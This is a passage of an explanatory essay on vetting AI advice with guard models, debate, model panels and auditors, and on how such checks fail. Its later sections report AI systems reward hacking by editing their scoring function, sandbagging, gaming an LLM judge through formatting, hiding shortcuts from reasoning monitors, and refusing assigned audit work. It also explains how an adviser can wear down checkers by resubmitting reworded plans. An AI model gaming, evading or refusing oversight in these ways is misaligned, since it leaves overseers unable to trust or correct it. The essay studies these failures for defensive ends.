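Developers can already use a checker that reads a proposed action in context, without waiting for Scientist AI. These learned guardrails, or *guard models*, come without a guarantee. WebGuard, for instance, predicts how risky an action on a website is, using examples people have labelled. SafePred is also designed to predict risks that arise later.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests how well guard models protect computers operated by AI agents. The users' requests are harmless, and the danger comes from how the agent carries them out. For instance, an agent might destroy a file by saving a report under the same name.

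In the first part of the benchmark, the guard receives the user's request, a screenshot with a structured description of the screen, and the agent's proposed action. It must label the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. People labelled the 324 examples using the same information, marking 80 as allowed, 116 as unrelated and 128 as unsafe. To create many of the examples, the researchers interrupted an agent partway through a task and had a model invent a different task that could start from the same screen. The guard sees the first step of the new task but not the instruction behind it, so it can't rely on the agent's explanation of its own intentions.

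The best guard labelled 79.9 per cent of the actions correctly and got about 65 wrong. Its macro-F1, a score that combines missed cases with false detections and counts all three labels equally, was 0.80 out of 1. The guard did much worse on actions from tasks that the researchers had deliberately made hazardous.

Those hazardous tasks make up the second part of the benchmark. The researchers took 40 ordinary tasks that their agent could already complete and turned them into 45 new ones. They left each request unchanged but altered the computer's contents, for example by adding decoy files or protected settings, so that a tempting shortcut would do damage. Every task could still be completed safely. A program then checked whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had caused any damage.

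| | Completed safely | Completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Agent with the best guard | 62.2% | 33.3% |

In whole tasks, the number of unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15 with the guard, a difference small enough to be chance. The number of safe completions stayed at 28, so the guard didn't make the agent less useful overall. By contrast, the agents that Hong and colleagues tested with fixed rules often completed more of their tasks.

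A guard that labels four in five actions correctly can therefore prevent very little harm over a whole task. One likely reason is that the hazardous tasks contain the kind of action it is worst at judging. An unsafe shortcut looks like ordinary progress unless the guard detects a particular file or setting and identifies why it matters. The guard also receives only the current screen, so it may miss a warning that appeared several steps earlier. An approval gate could give its checkers the full history and let them inspect the files, but they would still have to recognise which details make an action dangerous.

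## Can a narrower system judge the advice of a more capable one?

A checker may need much of the knowledge that went into a recommendation to recognise a dangerous detail in it. An approval gate depends on the checker managing with less, which may be possible because judging an answer is often easier than finding one. Anyone can confirm that a key opens a door, for example, without knowing how to cut one. How much easier judging is depends on the kind of advice.

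| Recommendation | What a checker must know | How it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | The rules of logic and the exact statement to prove | By following the steps, which a simple program can do |
| A chess move | The rules, and how the game could continue after each reply | By calculating ahead, though rarely to the end of the game |
| A drug candidate | What the substance does in the human body, including effects nobody expects | Partly by simulation and laboratory tests, but in the end by giving it to patients |
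| A ten-year economic policy | How people, companies and other governments will react, and which results people want | By waiting ten years, and even then nobody sees what would have happened otherwise |

Everything that bears on a proof or a chess move is on the page or the board, so the checker needs only the rules and enough computing time. Judging a drug also takes data on how patients will react, which neither the adviser nor the checker has, and a trial will settle this better than a more intelligent checker could. A ten-year policy is harder still to judge, because a government can't run a proper trial of it, and economists still disagree about policies that ended decades ago.

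A narrower system can often help by answering an easier question than whether the advice is good. It might confirm that a chess move doesn't immediately lose the queen, or that a policy's budget adds up. Such checks stop some bad advice, but a policy whose budget adds up can still cause a recession.

A narrow checker that outperforms every person may still be weaker than the adviser it checks, even in its own subject. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a match that DeepMind announced in 2017. DeepMind's program AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the strongest chess program of the time, and won 28 and drew the rest. If people had used Stockfish to vet AlphaZero's moves, it would probably have rejected some of the winning ones.

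### Quick to check, slow to find

Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, precisely defines the difference between checking an answer and finding one. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up just 44,850 pairs of people (300 × 299 / 2). But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many to try.

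A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². It belongs to P if a computer can also find the answer in polynomial time. No one has proved whether P equals NP. If it does, every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ, but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), researchers have regarded this conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

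A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a stronger claim than P ≠ NP about an NP problem called 3-SAT. The problem consists of n switches and a list of rules. Each rule lists three switches and a position for each, and a setting of all the switches satisfies the rule if at least one of the three is in its listed position. The task is to decide whether any setting satisfies every rule. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, so each extra switch doubles the number. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time, for some constant c greater than zero.

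In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow reports that the new algorithm needs time of roughly

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is another constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough problems the exponent falls below cn, however small c is. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 for 65,536 switches and is still 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ switches, which is more than any computer could store.

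Researchers had used the now-refuted hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. For instance, it implied that no method of finding k people who are all friends with one another is essentially better than trying every group of k. These results may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them.

In practice it has changed almost nothing. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every setting on any problem with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the switches and rules). Fortnow adds that it gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he predicts that no version of it will ever beat the programs engineers already use for problems like 3-SAT.

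This theory doesn't settle whether people can safely vet real plans. An approval gate depends on checking being easy, whether or not finding solutions is hard. If someone discovered a practical algorithm that showed P = NP, the checkers would work as quickly as before, and people could find solutions without an adviser. The theory also describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger, which may reveal little about the problems people actually have. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow to use, or differ from NP while existing programs do well on everything people care about. And a problem is in NP only if its solutions can be checked quickly, which nobody knows how to do for a ten-year economic policy.

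Even with an exact specification, confirming that a plan is safe can be much harder than confirming that it is dangerous. If someone points to a leaking valve, an engineer can confirm the leak in minutes. But to confirm that nothing will go wrong, she has to rule out every fault that would matter. The Facebook problem has the same asymmetry. A list of 300 names proves that a group of 300 mutual friends exists, but nobody knows an equally short way to prove, in general, that no such group exists. A second capable AI that looks for faults could therefore greatly help a weak checker.

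The refutation of the hypothesis is a good example of a simple program judging work far beyond its own abilities. OpenAI's model found the proof, and Lean confirmed it. People had more trouble checking it. Xu Yue (2026) reported in China Science Daily that Russell Impagliazzo, who had proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, called the first version he received completely unreadable. He and his colleagues prepared a clearer one before OpenAI published the result.

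People also had to confirm that Lean had checked the right theorem, which Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers a bigger worry than bugs in Lean. Szeider examined the formal statement of the refutation and, in a note published a day after OpenAI's announcement, reported that it correctly expressed the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. This check required an expert, but the expert didn't need to be able to find the proof.

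### Mistakes that look right

Most advice comes without a formal proof, so a checker has to read it and judge. Researchers call it a *generation-verification gap* when a language model can produce a correct answer but nobody can reliably pick it out from the wrong ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that a method of combining several weak checkers narrowed this gap by 14.5 per cent on average. Simply pooling their scores was not enough, because some checkers were much more accurate than others.

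Checking an answer isn't always easier for a language model than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites research in which models could produce better work than they could judge, and another study that found models no better at checking answers than at giving them on a set of factual questions. This makes sense for a question such as when a building opened, because a model that doesn't know the date can neither supply it nor recognise it.

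*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that checkers caught a smaller share of wrong answers when a more capable model had written them. Presumably a strong model avoids the obvious mistakes, so the ones it does make are more plausible. GPT-4o was a more useful checker than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage shrank as the models they checked improved, and also on the hardest problems.

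This is a problem if people plan to keep the same gate while they upgrade the adviser. The upgrade should reduce the number of bad recommendations, but the checkers may miss a larger share of those that remain. A fixed limit, such as the reactor's 340 K, doesn't have this weakness.

People might instead try to train a checker that is more capable than they are. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes *weak-to-strong* research, which investigates whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels and outperform it. In the best-known experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 often performed almost as well as GPT-3.5, and well above the model that had labeled its training data. These models are now long out of date, but the result suggests that a capable model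 can use poor labels to work out what its trainers want. The resulting checker is a large general model, however, and people may have trouble noticing where it has learned their mistakes.

### Advisers that want the user to lose

In these experiments the models made mistakes without trying to deceive anyone. Miller and colleagues proposed a chess game in which the adviser may be hostile. Before every move, the player gets advice from an AI that plays much better. The AI's goal is either to help the player win or to make the player lose, and the player knows the odds of each but not which applies. Hostile advisers are common enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it, so advice can help only a player who can judge some of it.

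The player would at first be an AI too, so that it could train over millions of games, and people could take its place later. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, and could then only keep that move or switch to a suggested one, which would show whether the advice made a difference. Miller and colleagues particularly wanted to know how low an adviser's chance of being friendly could fall before the player ignored its advice. A cut-off of 40 per cent would be worse news than one of 20 per cent.

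A hostile adviser couldn't suggest obvious blunders without giving itself away, so it would have to recommend moves that look good and turn out badly a few moves later. A friendly adviser would also have trouble convincing a weaker player, because the best move can look absurd to that player and a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can. The player might follow only advice it understands, which would be safer but would give up the moves for which a stronger adviser is most valuable.

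Sometimes a player should follow advice without understanding it. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, and only the adviser knows which. A blind guess wins one time in ten, so the advice is worth taking if the adviser has more than a 10 per cent chance of being friendly. A chess player in a hopeless position also has little to lose. The operators of a failing plant may occasionally be in this situation, but most recommendations concern a plant that is running well enough.

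Miller and colleagues hoped someone else would build the chess advisers. Researchers have since run similar experiments with questions instead of chess moves. In a *consultancy*, one adviser argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. Many experiments assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in the judge's position. A checker that reads the adviser's reasons is also in that position.

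### Adding an opponent

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a second adviser that argues for the opposite answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues asked people to judge questions about stories they hadn't read, with human experts playing the part of the AI. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer. Many of the mistakes in consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the evidence that mattered.

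Khan and colleagues ran similar tests with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). With debate, weaker AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without help. But the judges in both studies couldn't see the stories, so debate may have helped mainly by revealing passages to them. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found little or no benefit from debate when weak AI judges could see all the information.

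*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when debate helps a judge that can see everything. A strong model writes a program or solves a logic puzzle, then argues that its answer is right. The same model, acting as a critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges the answer. The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone and how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1.

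| Strong model and judge | Task | Solved alone by each | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points |

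The last two results could be due to chance, but the other three are clear. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one in eight of the puzzles, yet it became much better at judging solutions when a critic helped it. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected about as many right answers as before. An approval gate that improved in the same way would approve less bad advice without rejecting more good advice.

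The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge tended to summarise an objection as one more opinion. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a gate could get most of the benefit from a single independent critique. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. They also haven't shown that it applies to subjects where no program can verify the answer.

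These results support pairing a weak checker with a capable critic more than using a weak checker alone. The judge improved because it had help from a critic as capable as the adviser. If the critic had not pointed out a fault, the judge would probably have missed it.

Other recent studies also found mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this may be chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having two advisers settle their disagreement step by step instead of debating. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average than with debate, perhaps because an agreement is easier for them to follow than an argument, but stronger judges did about 3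 per cent worse.

### How the odds change as the gap grows

Most of these judges were only moderately weaker than the advisers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap widens. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent, and rated both sides with *Elo scores*, which come from chess. If the overseer's score is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

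p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one game in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

Each model also has a general Elo score, which measures its overall ability. The researchers worked out how skill in each game rises with this score, then used those trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent with a general score 400 points above the overseer's.

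| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would get 50 per cent in Debate, so even the best of these results is poor. But the estimates come from older models that were told to play a role in fairly simple games, where the opponent is always trying to win. The results are a reason not to rely on a weaker general model to outwit a hostile adviser, but they don't give the error rate of any particular vetting system.

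The differences between the games are more useful to designers. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing, perhaps because they faced equally capable opponents. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from greater intelligence.

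Extra intelligence is sometimes no use. The researchers first tested their method on a game in which two players take turns to count upwards by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who starts by saying 1 and then always stops at 6, 11 and 16 is certain to win, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can add enough to make five. A child who knew this and went first would beat a superintelligence. A good approval gate should be designed to put its checkers in the child's position, and rules with exact limits can often do so.

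The formula also shows that a chain of overseers like Armstrong's would help only if the overseers already had an advantage. Suppose people trust one AI and want it to oversee another that is 400 points stronger. If the game favours neither side, the trusted AI succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Adding an AI halfway between them raises the chance of success at each step to 24 per cent, but the chance that both steps succeed is only 6 per cent. If the game gives every overseer an advantage worth 400 points, a single step succeeds half the time, while two steps succeed 76 per cent of the time each and 58 per cent together.

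### Soares's objection to separate services

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, doubts that dividing the work among narrow systems can avoid the difficulty. In a 2022 post on several researchers' plans, he argues that either Drexler's services will "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and be irrelevant, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to bring "a whole alignment problem (hard parts and all)" with it. He warns that he may have misunderstood the plans.

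He thinks the hard part comes when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but the goals its developers tried to give it do not. He compares this to human evolution, which favoured people who had more children but produced a species that invented birth control.

Drexler has replied that his argument allows the services to be superintelligent, because collusion among such systems is fragile under conditions that designers can quite naturally create. By contrast, davidad accepts that the planner in his own architecture may amount to a general AI, but relies on the specification and the verifier to keep it safe. He doesn't mind the charge that this avoids the problem of building an AI that humanity could trust forever, a problem he thinks people will have to solve later.

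An approval gate already assumes that the adviser is a general AI that may be misaligned, so that half of Soares's dilemma is no objection to it. The dilemma matters for the checkers, though not for all of them. Lean's kernel, for example, can judge proofs without general intelligence. Soares is much more convincing about advice such as a ten-year economic policy, because a checker that could predict the policy's effects would need nearly all of the adviser's knowledge, and people might have the same reasons to distrust it. Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to build a checker with that knowledge but without goals, and nobody has yet shown that it works.

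Drexler's reply is a good answer to the worry that checkers will collude with the adviser, but it doesn't help when an honest checker lacks the knowledge to spot errors in the advice.

Soares also expects undivided AI systems to become powerful enough to end the world before people with narrow services can prevent it. Better checkers can't answer this objection, because developers who don't use them won't benefit from them. The objection is a reason to regulate those developers, as Aguirre proposes, but it gives people who use a general adviser no reason to leave its advice unchecked.

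### Harm between the specialists

Even perfect specialists can miss a danger when they divide the checking, because each may correctly approve its own part of a recommendation even though the parts are dangerous together. For example, a patient's heart specialist and psychiatrist may each prescribe a suitable drug that should never be taken with the other.

The same can happen in the reactor, whose temperature target may not exceed 340 K. Suppose that a separate rule keeps the flow of cooling water at 70 per cent of its maximum or more. Suppose also that losing 5 per cent of the flow is as dangerous as one extra degree, and that the reactor is safe only if

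T + (100 − F)/5 ≤ 344

where T is the target in kelvin and F is the flow as a percentage (the figures are invented). At full flow, 340 K is safe. At the usual 336 K, a flow of 70 per cent is also safe, because the left side is 342. But if the adviser recommends 340 K and a flow of 70 per cent, the left side is 346. The temperature checker and the cooling checker both approve, and the reactor is in danger.

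The engineers could close this gap by lowering the temperature limit to 338 K, since 338 + 6 is 344. The gate would then reject 339 K even at full flow, where it is safe. Separate limits can't avoid this trade-off, because the highest safe temperature depends on the flow. To remove both the danger and the false alarms, the engineers need a checker that evaluates temperature and flow together. The heat simulator could do this if its model included the cooling system.

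Finding every combination that needs such a checker is harder. A plan with 20 parts contains 190 pairs, and more than a million possible combinations of any size. Most are harmless, but someone has to know which ones matter. An engineer would immediately think to check heat and cooling together. She might not connect a higher temperature with a postponed pump inspection and a decision to leave one operator alone at night, especially if different departments approve these changes.

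The natural remedy is a general critic that reads the whole plan and looks for connections that no specialist is responsible for. It doesn't have to prove that the plan is safe. If it can describe one specific way the parts might interact, the specialists can test that possibility with their own models while the gate holds the plan. But to recognise such connections, the critic needs knowledge nearly as broad as the adviser's.

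## How much bad advice would still get through?

No combination of specialists and critics will catch everything, so the people who run an approval gate need to estimate how many harmful recommendations will pass. In an invented example, an adviser makes 100,000 recommendations, of which 100 (0.1 per cent) are harmful. A single checker that misses 10 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the rest would let 10 harmful recommendations through and stop the other 90. It would also block 999 of the 99,900 sound ones.

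This gate cuts the rate of harmful advice about tenfold, from one in 1,000 recommendations to one in roughly 9,900 of those it approves. But only 90 of the 1,089 recommendations it blocks are harmful, or about 8 per cent, because sound advice is so much more common than harmful advice that even a low error rate on it produces most of the rejections. Reviewing these false alarms takes staff time, and people who find eleven of them for every harmful recommendation may start to approve escalated cases out of habit. If the adviser improved so that only 10 of the 100,000 recommendations were harmful, one would pass, and the harmful share of blocked recommendations would fall below 1 per cent.

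### Adding checkers

Now suppose the gate has five such checkers and all of them must approve. If their mistakes are independent, a harmful recommendation passes with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But a single false alarm is enough to block a sound recommendation. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent, so the gate blocks nearly 4,900 sound recommendations.

The checkers might also share a blind spot. Perhaps they all use the same incomplete table of limits, or none of them has data on the valve that causes the danger. If every checker misses the same 2 per cent of harmful recommendations, two of the 100 will pass, however many checkers the gate has. That is about 2,000 times the number calculated for independent checkers.

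The table also shows what happens if three approvals out of five are enough. In every row, each checker misses 10 per cent of the harmful recommendations overall, and false alarms are independent.

| Gate | Harmful recommendations that pass, out of 100 | Sound recommendations blocked, out of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10 | 999 |
| Five independent checkers, all must approve | 0.001 | 4,896 |
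| Five independent checkers, three must approve | 0.9 | 1 |
| Five with a shared blind spot, all must approve | 2 | 4,896 |
| Five with a shared blind spot, three must approve | 2.5 | 1 |

If the checkers share a blind spot, requiring unanimous approval stops an average of only 0.5 more harmful recommendations than requiring a majority, and it raises almost 4,900 more false alarms. But majority voting makes sense only if all the checkers test for the same thing, and the reactor's limits checker and heat simulator test for different things.

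A blind spot of this size would be easy to overlook. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A correlation of 0 means that the checkers' mistakes are unrelated. If the checkers have equal error rates, a correlation of 1 means that they always make the same mistakes. In the example with the shared blind spot, the correlation between any two checkers is about 0.18, which an engineer might reasonably call low.

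### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers relied on mistakes being independent long before anyone built AI checkers. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a program they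 trusted.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But in 1,255 of the tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students shared the same misunderstandings. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. About half of all the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults that the researchers analysed appeared in programs from both universities. Even the most experienced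 real-time programmer's version had several faults in common with other versions.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also raise the possibility that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. That would be a problem for an approval gate, because engineers will test each checker before they use it, and the mistakes that remain may be mostly shared ones.

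Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original conclusion was modest. The programs were short and all solved one problem, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that extra versions are useless. At most eight of the 27 programs failed together, so a vote among all of them would have given the right answer every time. But multiplying the programs' individual failure rates would not reliably show how often they fail together.

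It is also very hard to test whether the result is right. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. By the same arithmetic as for rare disasters, showing that five checkers together miss fewer than one harmful recommendation in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmful test cases, and the gate would have to stop every one.

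### Language models make the same mistakes

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with them again. Extra checkers are easy to produce for the same reason. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models, even those from different companies, often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

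Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

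All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. This count matters more for a gate that requires unanimous approval. Unanimous answers were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas with independent errors they would almost always have been right. Some of the 51 may have been matters of opinion, since the answer counted as right was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed. But differences in difficulty, as measured by that disagreement, explained little of the panel's shortfall.

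Questions about law show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. A gate that rejected advice whenever any model objected would benefit from that one model, but it would also reject sound advice whenever any of the 15 was wrong.

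Panels did not solve the problem in medicine either. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that panels of three models were unanimous in many of their high-risk errors. Checkers that estimate the chance of harm may make even more similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

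Many of these models are now old. Newer ones should make fewer mistakes, but if the trend in the 2025 study continues, a larger proportion of those mistakes will be the same from one model to another.

A checker can also make the same mistakes as the adviser. Gorbett and colleagues cite research by Panickssery and others in which language models, when judging text, preferred their own writing. An adviser and a checker built on the same model may therefore agree because they favor the same arguments.

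### How good are AI auditors now?

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured the error rates of recent models that read records of other AI agents' work. The records came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and people had already labelled the ones that contained misbehaviour. Some agents had cheated on a task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. One edited the function that measured its performance so that it always passed. Others had *sandbagged*, or hidden how capable they were, usually because researchers had told them to.

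With the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging. A checker that did as well as they did on sandbagging would pass 20 harmful recommendations out of the 100,000 and block 4,995 sound ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of the blocked recommendations would be harmful. It would miss more harmful recommendations and block more sound ones than the invented checker. These figures are only a rough guide, because an auditor reads a long record of finished work and a checker reads a proposal.

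The auditors could catch more misbehaviour only by raising many more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet good enough where it is vital to catch nearly every case, which is often where an approval gate is needed. Two of the models they tried, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit the records at all. A gate would have to treat a refusal as "cannot judge".

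METR had similar trouble when it investigated a hacking incident involving a large group of AI agents. It had about 1,300 records to read, some of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it gave much of the work to AI. It warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models it used, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. A checker that did this would accept the adviser's account of why a reactor needs more heat.

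### Trying again until something passes

These error rates describe a checker that sees each plan once. If an adviser can keep submitting new versions of a bad plan, a low error rate offers much less protection. Suppose each version has a 1 per cent chance of passing and the verdicts are independent. The chance that at least one of n versions passes is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 4 per cent for four versions and 63 per cent for 100. If the checker misses 10 per cent of bad plans, as in the first example, four versions are enough for a 34 per cent chance.

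How much retrying helps depends on the checker. The reactor's limits checker rejects 344 K however the advice is worded, but a language model may accept a reworded version of advice it had rejected. An adviser that receives reasons for each rejection can also do better than these figures suggest, because it doesn't have to guess what to change.

An approval is weaker evidence if it follows a rejection. Suppose a checker approves 99% of sound plans and 1% of bad ones, and the adviser only rewords its plan between attempts. A sound plan then has a 1% × 99% chance of failing once and then passing, and a bad plan has the same chance (99% × 1%), so the operators know no more about the plan than they did before they consulted the checker. The approval means more if the adviser corrected a real fault between attempts. It would therefore be sensible to limit the number of attempts, and to have a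 person look at what changed whenever a plan passes after several rejections.

### Training on the verdicts

Training can turn this kind of search into a habit. If developers reward an adviser each time a checker approves its advice, they reinforce whatever behavior led to the approval, including exploiting the checker's mistakes.

Chatbot developers have known this problem for years as *reward-model overoptimisation*. They train one model, the reward model, to predict how people will rate an answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The answers improve at first, but if training goes on too long, they get worse while the score keeps rising, because the chatbot has begun to produce answers that the reward model rates more highly than people would.

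*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an extreme case that researchers came across by accident while training a small model to answer questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. On a separate set of questions, the share of the model's answers that GPT-4o marked as correct suddenly rose from about 5 to about 95 per cent. But only 6.7 per cent of the answers marked as correct contained the right answer. The model had learned to format its answers with headings, bullet points and bold type in a way that GPT-4o accepted. This happened in only one of the researchers' training runs, but an operator who saw only the approval rate would have thought the model had become highly accurate.

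Training on verdicts can also make an adviser's reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, and the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

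The shortcuts themselves apparently became more common. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a statement in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although the run was small and not part of any product.

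An approval gate would be seriously weakened if it could not rely on the adviser's reasoning, because reading that reasoning is one of the best ways for a weaker checker to catch bad advice. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that GPT-4o could effectively detect reward hacking by a stronger model, o3-mini, by reading its reasoning. This could be far more effective than looking only at what o3-mini did.

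### When each checker leaves it to the others

Adding checkers can also change how carefully each one works. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams built on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. The researchers made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

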